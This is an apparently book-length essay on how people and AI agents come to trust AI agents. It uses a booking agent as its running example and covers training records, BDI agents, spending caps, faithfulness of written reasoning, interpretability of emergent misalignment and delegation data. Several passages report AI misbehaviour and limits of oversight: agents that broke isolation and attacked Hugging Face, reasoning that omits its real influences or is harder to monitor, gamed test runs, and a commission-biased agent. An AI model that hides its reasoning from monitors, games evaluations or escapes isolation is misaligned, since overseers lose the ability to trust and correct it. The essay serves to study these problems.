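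### Leaked questions, faults and responsibility

Records are more reliable evidence of what happened in training than of what an agent will do next. That is enough for several purposes, such as finding out whether a model has seen a benchmark's questions. When OpenAI suspected that models had seen SWE-bench Verified, it had to get them to reproduce the answers from memory. A tester with access to the training data could search it instead, although a search for exact wording would miss paraphrases. If she found 40 of a travel benchmark's 200 trips, she could recalculate the score on the other 160.

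Records also help people trace a fault to its source. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, mention a widely used image dataset in which researchers found child sexual abuse material. The dataset underpinned one of the first popular image generators, and the public knows about the problem only because outsiders could open it. For a booking agent, the useful record may be just a dated list of changes to its model, prompt and tools. If the agent starts booking the wrong nights, the developer could use the list to decide what to examine first. She would still have to test each change, since a fault that follows an update may have another cause.

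Finally, a record can identify who is responsible. Hu and Rong say that nobody can trace or remedy an agent's actions without a verified identity, though having one doesn't make the agent trustworthy. They describe a payment protocol, AP2, in which the user signs a mandate stating what the agent may buy and up to what amount. If the agent spends €2,400 under a €2,000 mandate, the user can prove that she didn't authorise the purchase, but if it spends €1,900 on a bad itinerary, the mandate proves only that she allowed the expense.

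An issuer that signs a rating of 0.985 without running the benchmark has likewise left proof that it made the claim, which a customer who loses money can use against it. Companies that give the AI Office incorrect information about their models also risk a fine. These risks give people who write records a reason to be accurate, provided that somebody can discover the false ones.

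## What can an agent's design and inner workings establish?

The cardholder can learn about an agent's past from its records. Someone with access to the agent itself can also examine how it stores its goals, which actions its tools permit and what happens inside the model when it chooses. This evidence might settle questions that behaviour alone can't. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* gives the example of an agent that runs a red light. Without access to what the agent knows, an observer can't tell whether it doesn't know the rule or knows it but gives something else priority. Likewise, an agent that recommends a $601 seat may have missed the $91 fare, which would be a fault of competence, or found it and passed it over, which would be a fault of willingness.

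### Explicit intentions

In an older kind of agent, the belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, anyone who can open the program can look up what it is trying to do. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) describes how the program stores its beliefs (information about the world, which may be wrong), its desires (objectives, which may conflict) and its intentions (the courses of action it has currently chosen). A programmer also writes a library of plans, each with a triggering event, a condition under which it applies and a list of steps.

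Rao and Georgeff explain why beliefs and desires aren't enough. The world changes while the program works. If it reconsidered everything after every change, it would use up time that it needs for acting, and if it never reconsidered, it would carry out plans that no longer made sense. A stored intention lets it continue until it has a good reason to stop. The program repeats a short cycle:

1. It reads the latest events and lists the plans that apply.
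2. It selects some of them and adds them to its intentions.
3. It carries out the next step of an intention.
4. It collects any news that has arrived in the meantime.
5. It drops the intentions it has fulfilled and those it can no longer carry out.

If the conference hotel fills up, a booking agent of this kind drops its intention to book that hotel. It still has the objective of booking a room for those nights, so it looks for another plan in the next cycle.

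An agent's persistence can be written as a rule that a person can read. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, specify an agent's commitment by the conditions under which it may drop a goal. Rao and Georgeff distinguish three policies. A *blindly committed* agent rejects any new belief or desire that conflicts with its commitment. A *single-minded* agent accepts new beliefs and gives up a commitment when they require it. An *open-minded* agent also gives up a commitment when its desires change. If fares for a conference trip rose above the budget, a blindly committed booking agent would carry on, while a single-minded one would stop once it believed that no affordable trip was left. If the cardholder decided to skip the conference, only the open-minded agent would be sure to adopt her new wishes and stop.

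Rao and Georgeff applied these ideas in an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport. One of its agents worked out the order in which aircraft should land. It kept to that order until it believed that all of them had landed, or that the next one couldn't arrive at its assigned time. A change in the wind alone did not make it recalculate. Someone could know this from reading the program, without watching any landings.

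### What a proof about intentions covers

Reading a program becomes unreliable when it has many plans that affect one another. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, use model checking instead, in which a computer goes through every possible run of a program and tests whether a stated property always holds. In one of their examples, two robots work in the rubble after an earthquake. A search robot looks for a buried person on a grid of nine squares, and a lifting robot then removes the rubble. In simplified notation, they proved the following about the lifting robot:

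B(a human is at this position) ⇒ ◇ (I(free the human) ∨ B(the human is free))

B stands for "believes", I for "intends", ◇ for "at some point in the future" and ∨ for "or". If the robot believes that a human is at a certain position, it will eventually either intend to free that person or believe that the person is free. Here, "intends" means that the goal is in the robot's store and the robot has selected a plan that can achieve it. This has the role that the socio-cognitive model gives to willingness, though a philosopher may doubt that it is a real intention. The proof covers every combination of inputs that the checker allows.

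Dennis and colleagues couldn't prove that this robot would ever free anyone, because the rubble might never clear. To prove that the search robot would find the human, they had to assume that its sensors and motors worked and that the human stayed still. They say their guarantees concern the system's decisions and not its effects on the world. A similar proof for a booking agent might show that it never pays when it believes the total exceeds €2,000. The agent could still overspend if it wrongly believed that a price included tax. The proof would therefore justify the cardholder's belief that the agent is willing to respect the budget, but she would need separate evidence that it can read prices correctly.

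An explicit design can also let an agent answer questions about situations that haven't occurred. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a BDI robot for inspecting nuclear waste stores. An inspector could ask why it can't go to a certain point. The robot would try out the instruction to go there internally and report, for example, that the point is too close to a storage drum. A cardholder could ask a booking agent what it would do if the last room cost €150 too much. Luckcuck and colleagues hadn't built the system, and they note that existing agents would probably need changes to support these trial runs.

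### Dignum and Dignum's argument

Agents built on language models usually have no such store of intentions. Dignum and Dignum (2025) argue in *Agentifying Agentic AI* that observers can only infer such an agent's intentions from its behaviour, and that its past behaviour does not guarantee what it will do next. In their example, a user asks for flights to a conference. The agent books one that arrives just before the first session and another that leaves just after the last. The next time, it books a return flight on the morning of the last day because that flight is on sale. The user could have prevented this with a more careful prompt, but only by anticipating the problem.

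Taken literally, the argument would also rule out learning from a human travel agent's record. That record guarantees nothing either, yet people do learn from it. The argument is stronger for new circumstances. The first booking in the example fits both the goal of attending every session and the goal of finding a cheap flight on roughly the right dates. The user can't tell which goal the agent has until a sale comes along. If the agent had an explicit goal that controlled its choices, she could look it up.

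Some developers have agents write down their plans. Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, applies the BDI terms to language-model agents. Beliefs correspond to the agent's memory, desires to its goals and constraints, and intentions to its active plans and queued tool calls. But a model can depart from a plan it wrote, so Nowaczyk wants the surrounding software to adopt, monitor and revise plans by explicit rules. Without such rules, the cardholder can read the plan but must test whether the agent follows it.

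Dignum and Dignum propose starting with a classical agent and using a language model for specific parts of the work. In a booking agent, the classical part could hold the dates and the budget, while the language model interprets cancellation terms and suggests flights. If the language model suggested a return flight that left before the last session, the classical part would reject it. An explicit goal also makes it easier for the agent to decide when to stop searching. An agent looking for a flight from Amsterdam to Paris can stop once it has tried every sensible route, rather than book one through Rome.

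One objection is that this gives up much of the flexibility that makes language models useful. Dignum and Dignum describe classical agents as controllable but limited, because people have to supply all the agents' knowledge by hand. For example, an agent without a plan for a rail strike has to stop and ask the user. Dignum and Dignum reply that doing nothing can be better than doing the wrong thing, since the user can solve the problem immediately, whereas other agents may act on a bad booking before anyone notices it.

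Whether a classical agent or a more flexible one is better depends on the cost of unfinished and wrong bookings. Suppose the classical agent books 70 of 100 trips correctly and hands the other 30 back to the cardholder, while the flexible agent books 90 correctly and gets 10 wrong. If each trip handed back costs the cardholder €20 in time and each wrong booking costs her €300, the classical agent costs her €600 and the flexible one €3,000. If a wrong booking costs only €50 to correct, the flexible agent costs her €500 and is slightly better.

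Giving the language model more to do restores flexibility but weakens the guarantee. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes NatBDI, which runs the BDI cycle on beliefs and plans written in ordinary language. A language-inference model determines whether the agent's beliefs satisfy a plan's conditions. People can still read the cycle, but a proof about it wouldn't show that the model's results are correct.

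Working combinations of language models and rule-based agents exist for narrower tasks. *Controlled Yet Natural* (2025) adds language models to Lilobot, a rule-based BDI agent for child helpline training, while the rules still control the scenario's structure. A training scenario is easier to lay out in advance than a trip through several countries. *astra-langchain4j* (2026) cites a survey that found little work so far on building language models into classical agent toolkits, so the proposal remains largely untested for general-purpose agents.

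### Limits around the agent

A cardholder who can't establish what an agent intends can still limit what it can do. Permissions determine which tools and data the agent can use. An approval step holds back an action until a person confirms it, a spending cap limits payments, and isolation separates the agent from other systems. These controls have the advantage of not depending on the agent's intentions.

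Nowaczyk thinks reliability depends mainly on architecture, and says it means keeping failures within bounds rather than having none. His main example is an agent that looks after the batteries of a fleet of vehicles. It can read sensor data and run simulations, but it can send vehicles only reversible commands with capped settings. If a check fails, the software blocks the command and alerts a human.

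Suppose the cardholder's bank enforces a cap of €2,000 on her card. An agent that prefers a sponsor's hotel will still prefer it, and can still book it for €1,900. The cap gives her no reason to raise her belief in the agent's willingness or persistence. It reduces what she can lose, and therefore how much she needs to trust the agent before delegating makes sense. On Castelfranchi and Falcone's simple rule, which compares expected gain with expected loss, the minimum is:

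degree of trust needed = loss from failure / (loss from failure + gain from success)

The table assumes that a successful trip is worth €600 to her.

| Safeguard | Largest loss | Degree of trust needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | €5,000 | 0.89 |
| Spending cap | €2,000 | 0.77 |
| Spending cap and refundable bookings | €400 | 0.40 |

If her degree of trust in the agent is 0.57, she should delegate only with both safeguards, although the agent is the same in all three rows. This is a numerical example of Castelfranchi and Falcone's claim that a safer environment requires less trust in the trustee. The example also fits their distinction between internal and external causes of success, because the cap changes only her circumstances.

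Each limit protects against a particular kind of loss. The spending cap doesn't protect her passport scan, which needs a separate permission. An approval step protects her from problems she can see. She may notice a wrong date before she confirms a payment, but not a cheaper fare that the agent left out. Tight limits can also prevent the agent from completing the task. A cap of €1,500 rules out a trip that costs €1,700, which lowers the opportunity for success in Castelfranchi and Falcone's formula.

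Limits also can't make an agent do good work. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* distinguishes goals that an agent must always respect, such as keeping a bank balance positive, from goals that it must reach, such as arriving at a destination. Respecting the first kind prevents bad outcomes but doesn't ensure progress. Caps and permissions can enforce the first kind, but an agent could comply with all of them without ever booking anything.

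### Do safeguards replace trust?

Hu and Rong treat technical constraints as a substitute for trust, so in their view a cardholder who sets a cap can manage with less trust in the agent. Falcone and Castelfranchi (2002), in *Issues of trust and control on agent autonomy*, argue instead that controls and guarantees build trust, and can produce enough of it for delegation when trust in the trustee's own willingness and competence would not be enough. Control also requires new forms of trust, including trust in the control itself and in whoever operates it. For example, the cardholder has to trust her bank to enforce the cap. Isolation can also fail, as OpenAI found in July 2026 when agents it had meant to keep apart communicated and attacked Hugging Face.

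Much of this disagreement is about what she trusts. A cap gives her good reason to trust the whole arrangement of agent, card and bank more, but no new reason to think the agent willing. The substitution view is right about payments above €2,000, because if the bank reliably refuses them, she needn't trust the agent not to make them. But it is wrong about the trip as a whole, because she still depends on the agent to choose the dates, flights and hotel well within the limits.

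Some controls do change the trustee. *Trust and control*, an earlier paper by Castelfranchi and Falcone, distinguishes control that influences the trustee, to prevent mistakes or violations, from control that prevents damage after one has occurred. A human travel agent may take more care if he knows someone audits his bookings, while a refundable fare helps only after he has booked the wrong ticket. AI agents can also respond to the first kind of control. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, agents broke a rule less often when a user asked how confident they were in their last action. But this effect may last only while the user keeps asking.

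Falcone and Castelfranchi add that control can also make a trustee less reliable and reduce trust. For example, an agent that needs approval for every payment may miss a cheap fare while its user is asleep. A user who receives a dozen requests a day may start approving them without reading them, and then the approval step protects her much less than she thinks.

### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act. If an agent wrote that the $91 fare was cheaper but that this user could afford more, the cardholder would have direct evidence of what it was trying to do. But the text may be misleading. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) distinguish accounts that merely rationalise a decision afterwards from explanations that give testable evidence of why an agent acted as it did.

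A tester can check an agent's explanation by changing the fact it cites. Suppose an agent using a simulated booking site writes that it chose a hotel for its free cancellation. The tester could remove that feature and run the task again. If the agent still chooses the hotel, free cancellation can't have been the whole reason.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a hint led a model to change its answer, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. A model may also need to write out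 more of its reasoning to plan a long trip than to answer a multiple-choice question.

Such omissions make it risky to treat innocent-looking reasoning as proof of good intentions. Suppose a hotel's commission influences 10% of an agent's recommendations, and the agent admits this in 25% of those cases and never claims it falsely. If the cardholder reads the reasoning and it doesn't mention a commission, the chance that one influenced the recommendation falls only from 10% to 7.7%. If the reasoning does mention one, she can be sure it had an influence. Investigators also learned about the motives of the agents that attacked Hugging Face largely from such incriminating passages.

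OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. This makes an absence of suspicious reasoning less reassuring, though it doesn't show that the model has worse intentions. If the agent in the example admitted the commission's influence in only 5% of cases, innocent reasoning would lower the chance that the commission had influenced it from 10% to 9.5%, so even a careful cardholder would learn very little from reading it.

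### Inside the model

Interpretability research examines a model's internal activity, so it doesn't have to rely on what the model writes. In a study of emergent misalignment, Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after narrow training that made it misbehave broadly. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the activity down into many separate patterns, called features. They associated one especially important feature with toxic characters in text. Strengthening it artificially made the original model give misaligned answers, and weakening it in a misaligned model reduced them. Its activity also helped to predict whether a model would be misaligned.

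This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the feature and saw the behaviour change. It also comes closer than an agent's written reasoning to showing what produces its choices. But Wang and colleagues had trained the misaligned models themselves and could compare them with the original. A cardholder has one agent, no version she knows to be sound to compare it with, and usually no access to the model's internal activity. She would have to depend on the developer or an outside examiner with that access.

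The feature also corresponds to a general tendency, which is much less specific than an intention to keep a particular trip within budget. In a BDI program, the programmer decides what each stored goal means, whereas Wang and colleagues had to infer the feature's meaning from the text that activated it and from its effects. Finding the feature inactive wouldn't rule out other causes of bad behaviour. For example, an agent might recommend expensive hotels because of a sentence in its instructions, even if the model showed no sign of a toxic character.

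A result about the behaviour the cardholder is worried about would be more useful to her. Researchers might find a feature that becomes active when an agent favours a sponsor's hotel, and show that suppressing it makes the agent recommend the hotel that suits her best. That would be good evidence that the feature is one cause of the bias, but they would still have to test whether the agent also chose well when the sponsor was an airline.

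## What do people and AI agents base their trust on in practice?

A developer could publish sound benchmark results and complete training records for its agent, and the cardholder might still choose another agent because a friend likes it. Measured properties can't justify her trust if neither she nor anyone she listens to considers them. Researchers can test whether people respond to such properties by making a system better or worse and seeing whether their trust changes, an approach based on Jacovi and colleagues' test for warranted trust. They can also ask people how much they trust AI, or record what people let agents do. These methods can give different results for the same trustor, whether a person or a language model.

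### What changes people's trust

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) examined how a model's stated accuracy affects people's trust in it. Laypeople made predictions, saw the model's predictions, and could then revise their own. The researchers varied both the accuracy participants were told and the accuracy they saw in use. They measured trust by asking participants about it and by counting how often participants switched to the model's prediction. Stated and observed accuracy both affected trust, and the effect of stated accuracy could depend on what participants had observed.

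People therefore take a published score into account without simply adopting it. The experiment concerned single predictions, though, and the cardholder seldom gets such clear feedback about an agent.

Explanations are a less dependable influence on trust. Baltes and colleagues cite studies in which explanations didn't consistently increase trust and in many cases reduced it. Less trust can be the right response if an explanation exposes an error. But people sometimes trust a system because it seems to have explained itself when it hasn't. For example, a cardholder might trust a booking agent that writes "I compared fourteen airlines" even if it compared none.

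People may also generalise too far from limited evidence. *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans* (Lerman and Dover, 2025) compared human participants with language models in five situations: rating a senior manager, lending to a business owner, donating to the founder of a nonprofit, joining a guided trip, and leaving children with a babysitter. Each trustee was described as high or low in competence, benevolence and integrity. Human participants rated a highly competent manager 1.57 points above an incompetent one, and the differences for benevolence and integrity were almost as large. However, their judgments of the three qualities were strongly correlated, so someone who seemed competent also seemed kinder and more honest, which psychologists call a halo effect.

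These participants judged people, so the result may not carry over to AI. If it does, a cardholder whose agent finds three good fares will also believe it is careful with passports, although the fares are no evidence of that. The cardholder's trust would have what Lee and See call poor specificity.

### What people say about their trust

A questionnaire can show which attitudes people bring to AI before an experimenter changes anything. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, developed one from earlier trust scales, interviews and two waves of surveys in China and the United States. Using factor analysis, which finds groups of questions that people tend to answer alike, they derived four groups from 1,546 respondents: affective trust, competence trust, benevolence and integrity, and perceived risk. They tested the grouping on a sample of 1,426.

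Sun and colleagues found that benevolence and integrity form a single group, whereas Mayer and colleagues treat them as separate qualities. Perhaps users don't distinguish an AI system's goodwill from its principles because they see both only through the same polite conversation. Affective trust does form a separate group. This shows only that people feel an emotional bond with AI, not that the bond is a good reason to trust it, which Knowles and colleagues doubt. Sun and colleagues also sorted respondents into six profiles with different combinations of trust and distrust, so an average trust score for all users may describe few of them.

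People tend to carry trust over from a familiar thing to a new one, which researchers call trust transfer. The transfer is stronger when the tasks are similar. Someone who has had years of good service from her phone and her search engine may trust a booking agent on that phone before it has booked anything. Her trust in the agent is then based on evidence about other systems.

What people say about their trust in a questionnaire also doesn't necessarily predict whether they rely on an AI system. Baltes and colleagues note that many developers use AI assistants even though they distrust their accuracy. The large yearly survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, shows the same pattern. According to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* (2025), the share of respondents who trusted the accuracy of AI-generated code fell from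 43% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, while the share who used AI tools or planned to rose from 76% to 84%. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), 46% actively distrusted the tools' accuracy and only 3% trusted it highly.

Trust could have fallen because developers had used the tools more and found more faults, in which case their trust was becoming better calibrated. It could also have fallen because more reluctant people had started using them. The survey can't be used to tell which explanation is right, since it measures opinions of the tools and not how well they work.

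Entrepreneur's *Here’s What a Survey of 30,903 Professionals Reveals About Work and Burnout* (2026) reports that the survey's latest edition has answers from 30,903 developers in 169 countries. Nearly half said they trust AI when they can verify its work, but only 6.6% trust it for important decisions, according to @IT's *PythonでもSQLでもない、2026年「最も使う言語」* (2026). Trusting AI when its work can be verified requires little trust, since a developer who checks the result doesn't depend much on the AI getting it right. Neither figure is directly comparable with the 33% who trusted AI's accuracy in general in 2025. Our World in Data cautions that respondents aren't a random sample of developers, because frequent visitors to the survey's website are more likely to see it.

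Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, calls developers' scepticism "a critical safeguard" in TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout*, but it can only be one if sceptical developers check AI-generated code. Sonar, which sells software for checking code quality, surveyed more than 1,100 developers who had used AI at work. @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026) reports that 96% didn't fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project. At least 48% (96% − 48%) therefore neither fully trusted the code nor always checked it.

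Sonar has an interest in presenting this as a problem, and some of these developers may be behaving sensibly. Complete trust is a high standard, and someone who checks payment code but doesn't check a throwaway script would count among the 48%. A better survey would measure whether people check more when a mistake would do more harm.

Answers to questions about trust can also depend on something other than trust. The programming-tool company JetBrains surveyed 28,945 developers in 2026. IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026) reports that 60% of those with one or two years' experience thought AI's solutions were better than their own, compared with 47% of those with 16 years or more. If experienced developers write better code, both groups could have the same opinion of the AI and differ only in what they compare it with, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that experience makes developers more suspicious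 of AI.

### What people let agents do

Usage records don't depend on self-reports. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how much freedom users give Claude Code, its programming agent. By default, the agent had to ask for permission before each action, but users could set it to proceed automatically. According to an unofficial summary on jc-aiwiki, automatic approval rose from about 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% among those with 750 or more.

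Anthropic wrote that the gradual increase suggests "a steady accumulation of trust", in a passage that The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces. Anthropic also acknowledged that some users may simply have changed the default setting as they learned the product, because they preferred more independence.

The rate of automatic approval could double even if no individual user changed. Suppose 100 people start using an agent and 20 of them approve everything automatically from the first day. If 50 of the others dislike the agent and stop using it, 20 of the remaining 50, or 40%, approve everything. Nobody has come to trust the agent more, but a comparison of new and experienced users would suggest that they had. To rule this out, researchers would have to follow the same people over time.

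Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. The rate rose from 5% to about 9%, and Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* says that these users step in when something seems unusual. They may have changed how they supervise the agent rather than how much they trust it. Likewise, the cardholder might stop approving each payment and instead watch the list of bookings, ready to stop the agent. She would be delegating more, but partly because watching the list is less tiresome than approving each payment.

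Anthropic's study also suggests that people still give agents less freedom than the agents can handle. That doesn't necessarily mean people trust agents too little, because an agent may manage a long task only half the time, and someone who needs the work done properly every time has good reason to assign shorter tasks.

People who keep the approval step may still approve requests without carefully reviewing them. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users approve 97% of permission requests, and suggests that review can become habitual. The approval rate alone can't show whether this has happened. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, someone who judges every request correctly approves 99.9% of them, almost the same as someone who approves them all without reading.

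Anthropic says that people in its tests caught only 13.6% of disguised dangerous commands, while auto mode, in which software screens the agent's actions instead of asking the user to approve each one, caught 89%. Anthropic has a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions, and people may do better with undisguised commands. Still, the result suggests that a click on "approve" is often weak evidence that the user has judged the action at all.

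Anthropic has since made auto mode the default on several of its plans. Users who never open the settings will now count as delegating, so future delegation figures will be an even weaker measure of trust. According to Anthropic, business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program), so some may delegate for the extra output while trusting the agent no more than before. A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, but the larger sample doesn't solve this problem because session logs record what users allowed, not why.

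### How language models judge people

An AI agent can also be the one that trusts. For example, a travel company might let an agent decide which customers get a refund without a receipt, which would require it to judge how much to believe them. Lerman and Dover ran 43,200 simulations with five models from OpenAI and Google, using the same situations they gave their human participants. They infer trust from the models' output and call it "emulated", without claiming that a model has an attitude towards anyone.

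The models usually responded to competence and integrity in the expected direction, as the human participants did, but much more strongly. On average they rated a highly competent manager 3.58 points above an incompetent one, more than twice the human difference of 1.57. The three qualities also explained much more of the variation in the models' decisions than in people's. The models showed a weaker halo effect, so they came closer than people to the textbook account of three separate qualities.

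The models' orderly ratings don't make them better judges. The descriptions stated the three qualities in words, so a model only had to translate those words consistently to produce such ratings. A real customer who wants a refund may describe himself as honest even if he isn't. Lerman and Dover suggest that models may give too much weight to explicitly kind language, which human participants treated more warily when money or responsibility was at stake.

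The models also responded to things that shouldn't matter. Some consistently favoured older and male loan applicants, and some changed their donations according to the recipient's religion. Human participants showed weaker and less consistent biases of this kind. In the loan and donation tasks, some models counted benevolence in a person's favour and others counted it against them. A travel company that replaced its agent's model without changing any of its rules might therefore start refusing refunds to customers whose claims the old model would have accepted.

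### Asking an agent whether it trusts another

A booking agent dealing with a hotel's agent has to decide how much of the information it receives to accept. In *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) set up conversations between two copies of the same model, one as trustor and the other as trustee. They tried to build trust through three rounds of small talk, a prewritten friendly conversation, or instructions to the trustor that described an existing relationship.

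The researchers then measured trust in three ways. The trustor answered a questionnaire that psychologists use for couples, including questions about faith in the partner. It also played investment games, in which it could give the trustee money in the hope of getting more back. Finally, the trustee argued against the trustor's answer to a contested question, and they recorded whether the trustor changed its answer. The trustee used the same argument regardless of what had happened earlier.

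The results conflicted. When the trustee used humour in its small talk, the trustor's score for faith rose by 12 points out of 100, averaged over GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3. The share of its $1,000 budget that the trustor invested fell by 10 points. On one set of questions, the trustor gave in to the trustee's arguments more often, with the rate rising by 16 points. Depending on the measure, a researcher could conclude that the same small talk builds trust, reduces it or makes the trustor easier to manipulate.

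Buyl and colleagues also calculated correlations across all 24 variants of their trust-building methods. The correlation between stated faith and investment from the $1,000 budget was −0.54, so variants that did more for stated faith tended to do less for investment. Most of the other correlations between questionnaire answers and the models' behaviour were weakly negative. Because these figures compare variants rather than individual agents, they don't show that an agent which professes trust will invest less than one which doesn't.

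It isn't obvious which measure captures trust best. An agent might invest out of something like generosity, or change its answer to be agreeable, rather than out of trust. The choice of measure for a particular use can depend on what could go wrong. If the cardholder is worried that a hotel's agent will talk her agent into an expensive room, the relevant measure is how easily her agent gives in to arguments, not how it answers a questionnaire.

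None of the methods gave the trustor any evidence that the trustee was reliable. The small talk covered subjects such as digital art, and the long collaborations described in the instructions had never taken place. Any trust they produced was therefore unwarranted by Jacovi and colleagues' standard.

In *Propensity to trust in Large Language Models*, Plebe (2026) found a similar gap between statements and behaviour in 19 models. All of them scored high on a questionnaire about their general readiness to trust, perhaps because developers train models to be agreeable. But they differed widely in simulations where they had to decide whether to entrust something to somebody. GPT-4o-mini adjusted its decisions to signs of competence, while Llama-2-7B delegated at much the same rate whatever information it had about the task and the trustee. The questionnaire couldn't distinguish models that respond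 to evidence from models with a fixed tendency to delegate.

### What an agent will pay to check

Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured trust by what an agent gives up when it doesn't trust another agent. In Chen's game, four agents each know the answer to one arithmetic puzzle, and they escape only if one of them volunteers the correct four-part password. Each starts with four coins and can spend one to check another agent's puzzle. A wrong password kills the agent that volunteers it. If nobody volunteers in a round, the game eliminates an agent at random. Three agents run on the model under test, and the fourth is a script, so Chen can decide when it gives a wrong answer.

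An agent that trusts the others should check less, but some models check a lot no matter who they play with. Chen therefore compared each model with a version of itself that remembered nothing from earlier games. The table gives the average number of checks per game and the average number of coins an agent had left at the end, counted as zero if it died or the team failed to escape.

| Model | Checks without memory | Checks with a reliable partner | Checks after a failure in the first game | Coins left with a reliable partner |
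|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 | 3.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 | 3.08 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 | 3.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 | 3.79 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 | 3.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 | 0.86 |

Four of the models cut their checks by roughly 60% to 85% once the scripted partner had proved reliable, so their trust, in the behavioural sense, followed the partner's performance. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. Comparing the models by raw counts of checks would be misleading, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked more often with a proven partner than GPT-5.4-mini did with strangers, even though Sonnet had reduced its checking far more.

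The timing of failures mattered as well as their number. Claude Sonnet 4.6 later aimed 57% of its checks at the scripted partner when that partner had failed in the first two games, but only 24% when it had failed in the first and fifth, even though the last failure was then more recent. Jøsang and Ismail's formula counts failures without regard to order, so it would give the partner the same score in both cases. Chen suggests that agents keep their memories as a compressed story, in which two failures in a row make a clearer pattern than two spread apart.

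Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that never formed trust, finished last in every scenario, whether or not the scripted partner failed. In the scenarios where the partner did fail, 99% of the model's deaths happened because nobody had volunteered a password. Chen concludes that requiring agents to check one another as much as possible does not guarantee safety, since an agent that never stops checking may never act.

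The game doesn't show that forming trust caused the better scores. Checks use up the coins that make up the score, and delay can be fatal, so agents that checked heavily were bound to do badly. GPT-5.4-mini reduced its checking only a little, yet with a reliable partner it ended with more coins than either Claude model, because it had never checked much. Flash may also have struggled to commit to a password for reasons unrelated to trust. In travel booking, rereading a hotel's cancellation terms takes almost no effort and a mistake may cost hundreds of euros, so the most suspicious agent might well do best.

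Fewer checks can therefore show that an agent trusts its partner, but not that it checks the right amount. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, compared models with a known best choice. They wrote 324 scenarios, each with three decisions about whether to rely on a partner, check its work, help it or take over. Because the rules specify every probability and cost, they could calculate which choice has the lowest expected cost, counting what the trustor would learn for later decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol chose best at all three stages in 96.9% of the scenarios, and the other six models did so in between 56.5% and 81.5%. (This skill doesn't make GPT-5.6 Sol a trustworthy trustee, as its gamed runs in Sediqin and colleagues' audit show.)

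The models often bought tests they didn't need. In 32 scenarios the best choice was to skip an optional test, but Claude Sonnet 5 bought one in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. In one scenario, an archive team could test a source for 0.30, and six of the seven models chose to, although the test would reduce the team's expected later losses by only 0.046. Of the 108 unnecessary tests the models bought, 61 couldn't have reduced later losses at all.

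Chu and Huang also gave each model 36 pairs of situations that differed in the partner's record or in how its performance came about. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its choice between the two situations exactly when it should have, but it made the best choice in both situations in only 86.1% of the pairs. In one pair, the best policy was to keep an ordinary contract after a partner's success and move to a performance-based one after a failure. Sonnet was right to choose more protection after the failure, but it chose too much both times, with a performance-based contract after the success and an even more protective one after the failure.

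The kind of experiment Jacovi and colleagues propose could miss this error, because it tests whether trust changes with the system's trustworthiness, not whether that trust is as strong as it should be. Better information wouldn't necessarily correct the error. In 24 of the scenarios, Chu and Huang gave the models the exact probability of each state of the partner, given the evidence so far. This removed some mistakes and introduced others, so even a model with the correct probabilities could choose the wrong degree of reliance.

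## How can different measurements support one decision to trust?

A trustor can have good evidence and still combine it badly. When the cardholder chooses an agent, she may have a benchmark score, the results of a propensity evaluation, a signed credential and notes from her own trial bookings. These measure different things on different scales, and they may not cover everything she wants to know. She can condense the evidence into a composite score, set it out in a profile, or arrange it as an argument for a particular claim.

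### Composite scores

*AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) calculates a trust score from a record of everything an agent did during a task. Ten modules each produce a score from 0 to 100, using fixed checks where possible and a language model as judge elsewhere. They cover areas such as planning, choice of tools, memory, security and faithful reporting of what a tool returned. The alignment module gives the model a harmful request and, if the model complies, scores how well it justifies itself. The trust score is a weighted average of the ten module scores, with weights from 0.06 to 0.15.

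An average can hide a serious fault, as three invented agents show:

| Agent | Security (weight 0.08) | Alignment (weight 0.10) | Each of the other eight | Weighted average | Score after the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 88 | 88 | 88 | 88.0 | 88.0 |
| E | 10 | 95 | 95 | 88.2 | 30.0 |
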